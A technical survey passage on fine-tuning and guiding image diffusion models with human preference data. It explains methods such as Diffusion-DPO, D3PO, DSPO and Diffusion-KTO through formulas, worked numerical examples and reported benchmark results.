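A second set of tests conditioned on a goal, such as a position in a maze, and needed no value function. Raising w from 1 to 3 improved the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. On the largest point maze the rate rose from 4% to 30%, and on one task with camera images it rose from 13% to 37%. Performance generally increased with w but sometimes fell again at high values, probably because the policy left the region covered by the data. A single shared network usually extrapolated better than separate networks for each label. None of these experiments used human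 judgements of images.

### Training a model to produce what people dislike

Image models follow prompts using guidance, which moves the output away from a prediction made without the prompt and towards one made with it. Most preference training ignores the prediction without the prompt. The same fine-tuned network makes both predictions, so the one that guidance moves away from also becomes more like what people want. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making that prediction with a blend of 60% fine-tuned and 40% original weights. This increased the difference between the two predictions, and automatic scorers rated the resulting images higher.

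Diffusion-NPO goes further and trains a separate negative model. Existing preference methods can do this if the developer swaps the winner and loser in each pair or replaces the reward R with 1 − R. The guided prediction is

ε_w = ε_neg(x_t, t, ∅) + w [ε_pos(x_t, t, c) − ε_neg(x_t, t, ∅)]

The two models must not drift too far apart. If their predictions were independent noise with a variance of 1, the result would have a variance of w² + (w − 1)², or 98.5 at a typical weight of 7.5. If the two predictions were identical, the variance would stay at 1. Wang and colleagues therefore build the negative model from three parts:

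θ_neg = θ + αη + βδ

where θ is the base model's weights, η the change from ordinary preference training and δ the change from reversed training. The factors α and β lie between 0 and 1 (this β is also unrelated to the KL penalty). Including some of η keeps the negative model close to the positive one, whose weights are θ + η.

For Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on pairs, adding the negative model raised the average PickScore from 20.98 to 21.58 and ImageReward from 0.11 to 0.31. On the larger SDXL, PickScore rose only from 22.57 to 22.69. In video generation, the results depended on which reward the negative model was trained to oppose. On prompts about people, a negative model trained to oppose PickScore raised that score from 22.55 to 23.35 but lowered the aesthetic score from 6.46 to 6.24. All of these scores are automatic. The method requires storing a second set of weights but no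 extra predictions, because ordinary prompt guidance already makes two per step.

The negative model may not need human preference labels. *Self-NPO* (2025) instead trains it on images whose generation stopped partway through. If such a model can also serve as the negative branch, some of Diffusion-NPO's benefit may come from avoiding generally poor images rather than from the preferences in the labels.

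### Preference-guided diffusion

Jiang and colleagues treat preference training itself as a condition. Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) starts from the base model and exaggerates what fine-tuning on pairs has changed:

s_PGD = s_ref + w (s_tuned − s_ref)

A weight of 0 gives the base model and a weight of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The contrastive version, cPGD, uses the separate models of preferred and rejected images described earlier, both trained with the ordinary denoising loss:

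s_cPGD = s_ref + w (s_pos − s_neg)

The fine-tuning can be brief because guidance amplifies its effect. Jiang and colleagues trained PGD's model for 2,000 steps and cPGD's two models for 500, with an effective learning rate about one-twentieth of that in the original work on fine-tuning diffusion models with pairs. Stopping early limits overfitting. In a toy test with four liked and four disliked clusters of points, prolonged fine-tuning on pairs reduced the variety of the model's samples. PGD with w = 3 moved most of the points to the liked clusters and kept more of the variety, but very large values of w reduced it again.

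PickScore, HPSv3 and CLIP scores on SDXL rose as w increased to about 6 and then fell. This pattern appeared after 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, though the fall was smaller with fewer steps. Raising w also made the images less natural and, beyond some point, chaotic.

The best weight, 6, is far above the weight cPGD needs in the exact theory, 1 − r_t, which is always below 1. The theory assumes models that have fully learned the liked and disliked distributions. After a few hundred gentle steps, the difference between the two models is probably only a fraction of the full gap, and a large w compensates. A weight of 6 is therefore specific to this training recipe, and the optimum should be different with longer fine-tuning.

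Training on the two sets also worked better when pairs with a clearer winner received more weight, so weighting and contrast can be combined. The guidance can transfer to a model with a different architecture. Differences between models trained from SDXL improved KOALA without training it, which was possible because SDXL and KOALA work on the same compressed representation of images.

PGD doubles the sampling time because two models process every noisy image, and cPGD triples it. Restricting cPGD to the first 10 of 50 steps reduced the sampling time to 1.4 times the base model's. PickScore then rated the guided image higher than the base model's in 70% of cases, compared with 79% with guidance at every step.

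Distillation removes the extra cost by training one network φ to reproduce the guided prediction ε̂:

L_distill = E ‖ε̂ − ε_φ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Jiang and colleagues distilled cPGD in 500 steps on the Pick-a-Pic images, without generating new ones. The distilled model kept much of the benefit and ran at the base model's speed. However, the training target fixes the weight w, so users can no longer adjust it freely.

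Merging the models' weights takes even less compute. For PGD, the merged model is θ_ref + α(θ_tuned − θ_ref), and α = 6 worked best. Merging approximates guidance if the predictions change almost linearly with small changes to the weights, which is another reason to keep the fine-tuning short. The error grows roughly with the square of the guidance weight w, so the team chose α by testing several values instead of setting it equal to w.

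### Several preferences at once

A single preference label can combine qualities that conflict. If people choose an image for its beauty even though it follows the prompt less well, training on that choice teaches the model to follow prompts less well. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the network a separate result for each dimension. Each result is a win, a loss or a tie against the other image in the pair, and the network receives the results as text, such as "win tie". Of the five dimensions, one is the human choice, and automatic scorers supply the results for the other four.

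Training starts with conditional fine-tuning on the preferred images and their results, then continues with a conditional version of the loss for pairs. On SDXL, the first stage alone improved the average scores only slightly. Training also randomly replaces some results with ties. Without this step, the network mainly learned aesthetics, which is easier, and matched prompts less well.

At sampling time, users choose the dimensions on which they want the image to win, and guidance steers it away from the losing condition and towards the winning one. The table shows how often two scorers rated the result higher than an image from unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5. CLIP measures how well the image matches its prompt.

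| Requested condition | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Win on all five dimensions | 91.8% | 57.6% |
| Win on aesthetics only | 95.8% | 49.3% |
| Win on CLIP only | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| Aesthetics switched from tie to win halfway through | 90.6% | 59.6% |

The requests change the images in the intended direction, but the dimensions are not independent, since asking only for a better CLIP score also improved aesthetics considerably. Switching the aesthetic condition halfway through sampling gave the best CLIP score. Composition forms early in sampling and fine detail late, so aesthetic guidance interferes less with the prompt if it starts later.

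A different approach is to combine models that already exist. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, represent each preference i by a favoured model and an unfavoured one, and add their differences to an anchor model:

s = s_anchor + Σ_i w_i (s_i⁺ − s_i⁻)

PGD and cPGD are special cases with one pair. In the general formula, a developer can choose all the models independently if they are compatible, and the weights can be negative. As with other forms of guidance, the result is not an exact sample from the combined distribution.

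The unfavoured model can be one built for another purpose. To avoid the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, Lu and colleagues used a public model trained to imitate that style as the unfavoured model. A negative prompt suppressed the style equally well but tended to turn the drawings into photographs, whereas guidance away from the style model kept them as drawings.

Models fine-tuned on preferred and rejected images can also form a pair. On 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, SDXL had an average PickScore of 22.11, and fine-tuning on preferred images raised it to 22.34. Pairing this fine-tuned model with the base model as the unfavoured side gave 22.33. Replacing the base model with one fine-tuned on rejected images gave 22.43, so the rejected images added about 0.1, a little under half of the gain from fine-tuning on preferred images.

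Lu and colleagues also combined five pairs, each with a weight of 1, to improve general preference scores, safety, realism and the amount of red in the image. The combination beat SDXL on all five measures, which no single fine-tuned model did, although the score for red rose only from 5.91 to 5.94. Time and memory grow with the number of pairs because every distinct model must run at every step.

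## Direct fine-tuning from pairs of images

Guiding one model with separate models of preferred and rejected images adds computation to every image generated. Fine-tuning a single model with a loss that compares preferred and rejected images avoids this, so the model runs at its normal speed. The standard loss of this kind is Diffusion-DPO, which needs preference pairs but no reward model. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models in 2023.

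### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, p*, with an image's Bradley-Terry score f(x_0, c) as the reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(x_0, c) = τ log[p*(x_0 | c) / p_ref(x_0 | c)] + τ log Z(c)

Nobody can compute Z(c), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two images, A and B, for the same prompt. The term τ log Z(c) is the same for both and cancels:

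P(A preferred to B | c) = σ(τ log[p*(A | c)/p_ref(A | c)] − τ log[p*(B | c)/p_ref(B | c)])

DPO replaces p* with the model in training, p_θ, and makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. If A is always the preferred image, the loss is

L_DPO = −E log σ(τ log[p_θ(A | c)/p_ref(A | c)] − τ log[p_θ(B | c)/p_ref(B | c)])

This derivation is exact if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The log ratio between the trained model and the reference model replaces a reward model.

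### Replacing the likelihood

Diffusion models can't compute these probabilities as efficiently as language models can. Wallace, Dang and colleagues solved this problem with a series of approximations in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

The method first defines the reward and the KL penalty on the whole denoising path, from pure noise to finished image. A path's probability is a simple product of one-step probabilities. However, two models can produce the same images by different paths, so the penalty on paths is an upper bound on the penalty on images.

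The loss now has an average over paths inside the function −log σ. Because this function is convex, moving the average outside it gives an upper bound on the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Each training example can then use one randomly drawn noise level, with the result multiplied by the number of levels, T.

The paths should come from the model's own denoising process, given the final image. Lai and colleagues point out that this distribution generally has no closed form. Wallace and colleagues therefore add fresh noise to the final image, as in ordinary training. The two kinds of path have the same distribution only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

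Finally, each denoising step is a normal distribution, which reduces the comparison to squared errors in the noise prediction. The exact weight of these errors depends on the noise level, but Wallace and colleagues use a constant. Writing e for the trained network's error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² and e^ref for the reference model's error on the same noisy image, the loss is

L = −E log σ(−k[(e_A − e_A^ref) − (e_B − e_B^ref)])

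The constant k, usually written β, is the product of τ, T and the weight. Wallace and colleagues found that values from 2,000 to 5,000 worked well. These values look large for a KL penalty because they include the factor T = 1,000.

For models that predict velocity, developers usually replace the noise errors with velocity errors. On the straight-line schedule, the squared noise error is (1 − t)² times the squared velocity error. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a method for colouring old photographs, multiplies the constant by this factor, which keeps the original balance between noise levels. Omitting the factor gives high noise levels more weight.

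### One training pair in numbers

Suppose k is 2,000 and the reference model's errors, averaged over the entries of the noise, are 0.1200 on the preferred image and 0.1500 on the rejected one. The table shows three possible states of the trained network.

| State | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference model | 0.1200 | 0.1500 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
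| Preferred better, rejected worse | 0.1198 | 0.1503 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both worse | 0.1210 | 0.1525 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the preferred error has fallen by 0.0002 and the rejected error has risen by 0.0003. The bracketed term in the loss is therefore −0.0005, and the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313.

The gradient of the loss is

k σ(k[(e_A − e_A^ref) − (e_B − e_B^ref)]) (∇e_A − ∇e_B)

The factor σ(…) is the gradient weight in the table. It equals the probability that the trained model, used as a reward model, assigns to the wrong choice. The model therefore learns most from pairs it ranks wrongly and little from pairs it has already learned. Because k also multiplies the gradient, Wallace and colleagues make the learning rate inversely proportional to k.

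### When the preferred image also gets worse

The last row of the table has the lowest loss, although the network denoises the preferred image worse than it did before training, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. A squared error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so the network can always lower the loss by denoising the rejected image worse.

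*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic, where both errors rose while the gap between them widened. With longer training, PickScore stopped improving or fell, and the images became oversaturated and developed unnatural textures. *PrefPI* (2026) reports similar instability when a model repeatedly trains on its own new outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where DPO can push the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero.

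The cause is that both images share the network's weights. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two errors. Ignoring the gradient weight, a small training step of size η changes the preferred image's error by about

−η(‖g_A‖² − g_A·g_B)

If g_A has length 1, g_B has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then g_A·g_B is 1.6 and the preferred image's error rises. Similar images tend to have similar gradients, which makes this problem more likely. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) finds the same effect in video models and adds a penalty whenever the trained model does worse than the reference model on the preferred clip.

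Fu and colleagues instead shrink the rejected image's gradient by a factor

λ = (1 − μ) ‖g_A‖² / (g_A·g_B)

limited to between 0 and 1. When g_A·g_B is zero or negative, the rejected image does no harm and λ is 1. In the example, μ = 0 gives λ = 0.625, which exactly cancels the increase. Comparing gradients for all the weights made training 72% slower, so they use gradients with respect to the network's output, which cost almost nothing. A larger safety margin μ compensates for the approximation. The guarantee holds only for small steps.

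With this change, Stable Diffusion v1.5 averaged an ImageReward score of 0.62 on the HPS prompts, compared with 0.17 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. But fine-tuning on only the preferred images gave 0.66. The researchers used μ = 0.9 for this model, which cuts the rejected image's influence to a tenth of the estimated safe limit or less, so the method was close to plain fine-tuning. The rejected images mattered more for SDXL, where plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02 and the safeguarded version to 1.03.

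### The 2023 experiment on SDXL

Despite this weakness, Diffusion-DPO clearly improved SDXL in its original test. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the untied pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2, which cover 58,960 prompts. The images came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each training step used 2,048 pairs, and k was 5,000.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the fine-tuned model's images with the original's. Five people judged each comparison, and the majority vote decided the winner. The fine-tuned model won 70.0% of comparisons on PartiPrompts and 64.7% on the HPS prompts. It also won 69% and 64% of comparisons, respectively, with the full SDXL system, which adds a second model to refine details and has almost twice as many parameters.

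Majority voting makes these win rates higher than the share of individual votes. If every comparison were equally contested, 61% of individual votes would be enough to win the majority in 70% of comparisons. The advantage is still far too large to be due to chance, since PartiPrompts alone has 1,632 prompts.

People mostly preferred the new images for their vivid colours, dramatic lighting and fine detail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some people prefer quieter scenes. When the models edited images, people preferred the fine-tuned model's edits in 65% of cases and the original model's in 24%, with 11% ties.

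Another test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 used automatic scorers to label the winner of each pair. Labels from PickScore improved both visual appeal and how well images matched their prompts. Labels from an aesthetic scorer improved visual appeal but made images match their prompts less well.

### D3PO: each denoising step as a decision

Diffusion-DPO adds artificial noise to finished images, but a developer who generates the images can save the real denoising paths. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses these paths in a method called D3PO, which treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is to choose the next, slightly cleaner image.

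A person compares only the two finished images. D3PO then assumes that every step on the way to the preferred image was better than the corresponding step on the way to the rejected one. The loss for each step is

L_t = −E log σ(τ log[p_θ(A_{t−1} | A_t, c)/p_ref(A_{t−1} | A_t, c)] − τ log[p_θ(B_{t−1} | B_t, c)/p_ref(B_{t−1} | B_t, c)])

These one-step probabilities are normal densities, so they are easy to compute. Training on one step at a time also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that keeping the gradients for a whole path would take more than 100 gigabytes.

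The assumption about steps is crude, because a run might produce a good composition early on and then a malformed hand near the end. The derivation also omits a normalising constant that depends on the current noisy image. If both runs start from the same noise, the constants cancel at the first step, but after that the noisy images differ, so the constants can too.

D3PO used direct human labels in several tests. In one, which aimed to reduce malformed hands, people sorted 1,000 images in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose. In a similar test on anime characters, people marked the deformed images, and the method turned these binary labels into pairs by counting every unmarked image as better than every marked one.

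D3PO's largest test measured how well images matched their prompts. In each of ten rounds, 16 people compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts. The model produced new images after every round, so training required about 40,000 new comparisons, whereas Diffusion-DPO can reuse an existing dataset. In the final evaluation, raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on preferred images.

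### DSPO: matching the preferred score

Diffusion-DPO fits a classifier of choices, but pretraining fits a score function. Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025), in *DSPO*, keep the pretraining objective and change its target. By Bayes' rule, the target is the ordinary score plus the gradient of the log probability that an image is preferred:

s(x_t, t, c) + ∇ log σ(f(x_t, c) − f(B_t, c))

This resembles the formula for the liked score, with "liked" replaced by "better than this particular rejected image". DSPO takes the reward f from the trained model's own errors, as Diffusion-DPO does. After dropping some factors that depend on the noise level, Zhu and colleagues train on noised preferred images with the loss

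L = E ‖(ε_θ − ε) − b(ε_θ − ε_ref)‖²

where b is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. Once the model ranks a pair correctly with confidence, b is close to zero and the loss becomes the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image. The rejected image affects training only through b.

For a fixed b below 1, the best prediction is

ε_ref + (ε̄ − ε_ref)/(1 − b)

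where ε̄ is the average noise in preferred images that could have produced x_t. This is the formula for preference-guided diffusion with a weight of 1/(1 − b), so b = 0.5 corresponds to w = 2. DSPO in effect trains the network to produce a guided prediction, with stronger guidance for pairs that it ranks wrongly.

The table shows how often automatic scorers preferred each fine-tuned model's image to the original model's, in percent, on the HPS prompts.

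| Training | SD v1.5, PickScore | SD v1.5, HPS | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred images only | 79.0 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 45.3 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 76.1 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 80.8 |
| DSPO | 79.9 | 92.6 | 72.6 | 83.5 |

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, DSPO barely beats plain fine-tuning on the preferred images. On SDXL, plain fine-tuning makes the model much worse, because the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are generally worse than SDXL's own. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the training data's score with the reference model's score when they trained SDXL. When a model's images are better than those in its dataset, the useful information is in the difference between the two images in each pair.

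### Keeping the original noise

Diffusion-DPO adds new random noise to a finished image each time it appears in training, even though the model generated the image from one particular noise sample. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) save that sample and reuse it in training. Their method, PNAPO, is for rectified flow models. These models follow nearly straight paths from noise to image, so the usual straight-line mixture of image and noise, computed with the saved noise, approximates the intermediate image from generation.

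The loss is otherwise the same as Diffusion-DPO's, but with velocity errors instead of noise errors. Lu and colleagues show theoretically that keeping the real starting noise brings the assumed path closer to the model's actual path.

PNAPO also varies k. It uses a smaller value when the two images have similar rewards and gradually halves k between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) provides independent evidence that the size of the reward gap matters. With four generated images per prompt, training on the pair with the largest difference in ImageReward was faster and gave better results than training on all pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest difference gave poor results.

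Lu and colleagues generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts and used HPSv2.1, an automatic scorer, to choose the winner of each pair. They tested the two changes separately on FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image model.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 30.84 | 22.97 |
| With saved noise | 31.08 | 23.06 |
| With varying k | 30.96 | 23.00 |
| With both | 31.71 | 23.19 |

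Each change helps a little, but combining them helps much more. Training took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, the score rose from the original model's 0.65 to 0.69, while Diffusion-DPO scored 0.66.

The evidence from people is weaker. Ten participants judged 20 pairs each and chose PNAPO's image 56% of the time, but 200 choices are too few to establish such a small advantage. PNAPO also can't use existing collections of finished images unless someone saved the starting noise.

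Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, also object to deriving the training target from artificial noise. They fine-tune one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then use the two models' predictions as targets in place of the added noise. These targets are less random because a trained model predicts the average noise rather than a single draw. A second version needs no human labels because the reference model supplies both targets, one from the original prompt and one from a deliberately degraded prompt. Both versions still create the intermediate images by adding artificial noise.

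### Preferences without a single reward

The Bradley-Terry losses above all assume that each image has one score, so if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must also usually prefer A to C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

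*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) therefore replaces the reward with a game between two models. Each is trained to produce images that people prefer to the other's, while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its outputs. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, the models at equilibrium do too.

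Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization, approaches the equilibrium by having each new model play against the previous one. (It is unrelated to Diffusion-NPO, which trains a negative model for guidance.) The loss for each pair is

L = −E log σ(−k[(e_A − e_B) − γ(e_A^ref − e_B^ref) − (1 − γ)(e_A^prev − e_B^prev)])

where e^prev is the previous model's error. With γ = 1, this is Diffusion-DPO on newly generated images. With γ = 0, the model compares itself only with its previous version and can drift away from the reference.

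In each round, the model generated eight images per prompt. Five automatic scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a pair. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, γ = 0.5 gave an average ImageReward score of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for γ = 1. On SDXL, the win rate against the original model, averaged over the five scorers, rose from 72.0% to 77.0% on PartiPrompts and by two to three points on the other two sets of prompts. The win rate on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell slightly on all three sets.

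These experiments don't test whether the method handles circular preferences. An average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so a batch can't contain a cycle like the one among A, B and C. The same five scorers chose the training pairs and judged the results. The improvement therefore supports using the previous model as a second reference, but it doesn't show that dropping the single reward helps with human preferences.

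## Direct fine-tuning from single binary labels

Diffusion-DPO and later pairwise methods need two images for the same prompt. A like button records only one person's judgment of one image. Diffusion-KTO trains on these labels individually, so it needs something to replace the comparison with a second image.

### What is missing without a pair

DPO's formula for an image's reward contains a term that nobody can compute, τ log Z(c). The term cancels in the difference between two images' rewards for the same prompt, but it remains when there is only one image. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this term determines the direction of training. The optimal model produces an image more often than the reference model does if and only if the image's reward is above τ log Z(c), so this is the correct zero point for the prompt. It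 lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference model's images, and it moves towards the highest as τ falls.

Suppose the reward is the like probability, τ is 0.5, and the reference model produces two images equally often for each prompt. On an easy prompt, people like the two images with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and the zero point is 0.81. On a hard prompt, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the zero point is 0.27. The optimal model produces the 0.7 image less often than the reference model does and the 0.4 image more often, although people are more likely to like the 0.7 image. The zero-point problem arises again here because a single like or dislike contains no information about where the zero point lies.

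### Diffusion-KTO's objective

The replacement for the second image comes from a method for language models, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. They borrowed from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value uncertain amounts of money. People judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z_0, and its subjective value is

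(z − z_0)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 (z_0 − z)^0.88 for a loss

with the median numbers from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. A loss thus weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain, and each further dollar matters less than the one before.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to diffusion models. Diffusion-KTO maximises

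J = E U(y [R − Q])

averaged over labelled images and noise levels. The label y is +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one, so the same formula pushes R up for likes and down for dislikes.

R is the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model at one denoising step:

R = τ log[p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)/p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

As in Diffusion-DPO, this ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors:

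R ≈ k (e^ref − e)

R is positive when the trained network removes the noise better than the reference model. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), which applies Diffusion-KTO to robots, prints the two errors in the opposite order, as e − e^ref. Taken literally, that would reward a network for getting worse at removing noise from the examples people liked. Diffusion models that generate text need a similar substitute for the likelihood, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a bound on the likelihood to train them on "good" and "bad" labels.

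Q is the reference point. In theory it is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, multiplied by τ. In practice, Li and colleagues estimate it from each batch:

Q = max(0, average of R over mismatched examples)

The utility function U converts the distance from the reference point into a subjective value. The exponent in Kahneman and Tversky's curve makes it numerically unstable in training, so both KTO and Diffusion-KTO use the sigmoid σ. The sigmoid has a similar shape, flattening out for large gains and losses, but is symmetric. If a task needs loss aversion, Ethayarajh and colleagues restore it with separate weights for likes and dislikes.

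### Why the KL divergence can replace the second image

A short calculation for whole images shows why this reference point makes sense. Averaging DPO's reward formula over the optimal model's own images gives

τ KL(p* ‖ p_ref) = E_{p*}[f] − τ log Z(c)

Subtracting this from the log ratio of a single image removes Z(c):

τ log[p*(x_0 | c)/p_ref(x_0 | c)] − τ KL(p* ‖ p_ref) = f(x_0, c) − E_{p*}[f]

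DPO compares an image with one rejected image. Here the comparison is with the average output of the trained model for the same prompt.

The practical estimate is much cruder, because an exact one would require new samples for every prompt, which is too slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and average the log ratios. They avoid the correct matches because people have usually picked those answers for being unusually good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It is also a single number for the whole batch, so it can't give easy and hard prompts different zero points. Li and colleagues trained with two images on each of four GPUs, which leaves very few examples for each estimate.

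No gradient passes through Q, so it affects training only by changing how strongly each image counts. Suppose Q is 2. A liked image with R = 2 is exactly at the reference point, where the sigmoid is steepest, so training still pushes R up at full strength. A disliked image with R = −2 is already four units on the correct side, so training hardly affects it. A liked image must therefore gain more than the mismatched examples before training pushes it up less strongly.

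### How much each image counts

The gradient for one image is y U′(z) ∇R, where z = y[R − Q] and the slope U′(z) is the gradient weight. Relative to the reference point, z is positive when the model has moved the image in the direction of its label and negative when it has moved it the wrong way. Li and colleagues compared the sigmoid utility with two others. They call log σ(z), the utility in the DPO loss, loss-averse, and its mirror image, −log σ(−z), risk-seeking.

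| z | Sigmoid | log σ(z), as in DPO | −log σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

All these distances correspond to tiny changes in the network. Li and colleagues set k to 5,000, so if the errors are averages over the entries of the noise, as in the earlier DPO example, a change of 0.0008 in the error moves an image by four units.

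The sigmoid and the DPO utility, log σ, treat well-learned images almost identically, but they differ on images whose labels contradict the model. Suppose someone clicks "dislike" by mistake on a good image, and training on the other labels has already made the model more likely to produce similar images, so that z is −3. Compared with a label on an image at the reference point, the mistaken label has about a fifth as much weight under the sigmoid and almost twice as much under log σ.

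The sigmoid can also reduce the influence of correctly labelled images. If most raters dislike sparse line drawings but a prompt asks for one, a liked drawing may end up at z = −3 and lose as much influence as a mislabelled image there. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the gradients, an example's influence vanishes as its distance from the reference point grows. They note that this protects against mislabelled data but can also prevent the model from learning unusual examples, and they suggest lowering k and training longer. Halving k moves an image from z = −4 to z = −2 and raises its gradient weight sixfold, but k also multiplies the gradient, so the net increase is about threefold.

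The protection is also absent at the start of training, when the model is a copy of the reference model, every R is zero, and all images count equally, including the mislabelled ones. The sigmoid can reduce the weight of a wrong label only after the model has learned from enough correct ones, so it does not protect against a mistake that most raters make.

Wrong labels harm training with the DPO loss. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on them with Diffusion-DPO. Before this training, the model's average ImageReward score was −0.15.

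| Pairs swapped | ImageReward after Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.00 |
| 30% | −0.05 |

Swapping a fifth of the pairs cancelled about half the improvement. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) also found a steady decline under random swaps. Zhang and colleagues then reduced the weight of pairs whose labels persistently contradicted the model's predictions or for which those predictions were unstable. With this change and a margin that favours more reliable pairs, the score was 0.31 even with 30% of the pairs swapped. Discounting suspicious labels can therefore help a lot, but this experiment used pairs and a different weighting rule. Li and colleagues didn't test Diffusion-KTO with deliberately wrong labels.

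The clearest evidence for the individual parts of the objective comes from language models. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard preference dataset and tested it on school mathematics problems. The model solved 53.5% of the problems when trained with ordinary KTO, 49.5% without the reference point, and 42.5% with log σ in place of the sigmoid. It solved 40.0% when trained with DPO.

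### The two-dimensional test

Li and colleagues compared the three utilities on a problem they could plot, in which each "image" was a point with two coordinates. They trained a small diffusion model on points scattered around (0.5, 0.8) with a variance of 0.04, then fine-tuned it on two groups of points with a variance of 0.01. The desirable points were centred at (0.3, 0.8) and the undesirable ones at (0.3, 0.6). They drew 3,500 samples from each fine-tuned model.

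With log σ, training pushed samples so far from the undesirable group that they also left the desirable one. The risk-seeking utility, much like ordinary fine-tuning on the desirable points, reached the desirable group but still produced some undesirable samples. The sigmoid gave the best balance, although Li and colleagues show this only in plots, without a numerical measure.

The gradient weights may explain this. The centres of the two groups are only two standard deviations apart, so some undesirable points lie among the desirable ones, and even the best possible rule would assign about 16% of the points to the wrong group. The sigmoid gives these misplaced undesirable points less weight, but log σ keeps their weight near 1 for as long as the model produces samples around them, which pushes the samples away from the whole area.

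On real images, the sigmoid also had the highest average PickScore of the three utilities for the HPS prompts. Li and colleagues still consider the best utility an open question, because nobody has shown that people value images the way they value money.

### Making likes and dislikes from Pick-a-Pic

For Diffusion-KTO's main experiment, Li and colleagues made binary labels from the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. They labeled an image desirable if a user had preferred it at least once, and undesirable otherwise. This gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. The imbalance is unsurprising, because one image can beat several others in a row.

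The rule counts an image as desirable if it won at least one comparison, no matter how many it lost. Images that only ever tied would count as undesirable. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that accepted only images with no losses, but it gave a lower PickScore, possibly because an image often loses its last comparison only because the other image is even better.

Li and colleagues oversampled desirable images, drawing 80% of the training images from the desirable set, which worked better than the other shares they tried. This made an individual desirable image about 12 times as likely to appear as an undesirable one. For language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of undesirable ones, compared with 4 times in an 80–20 split.

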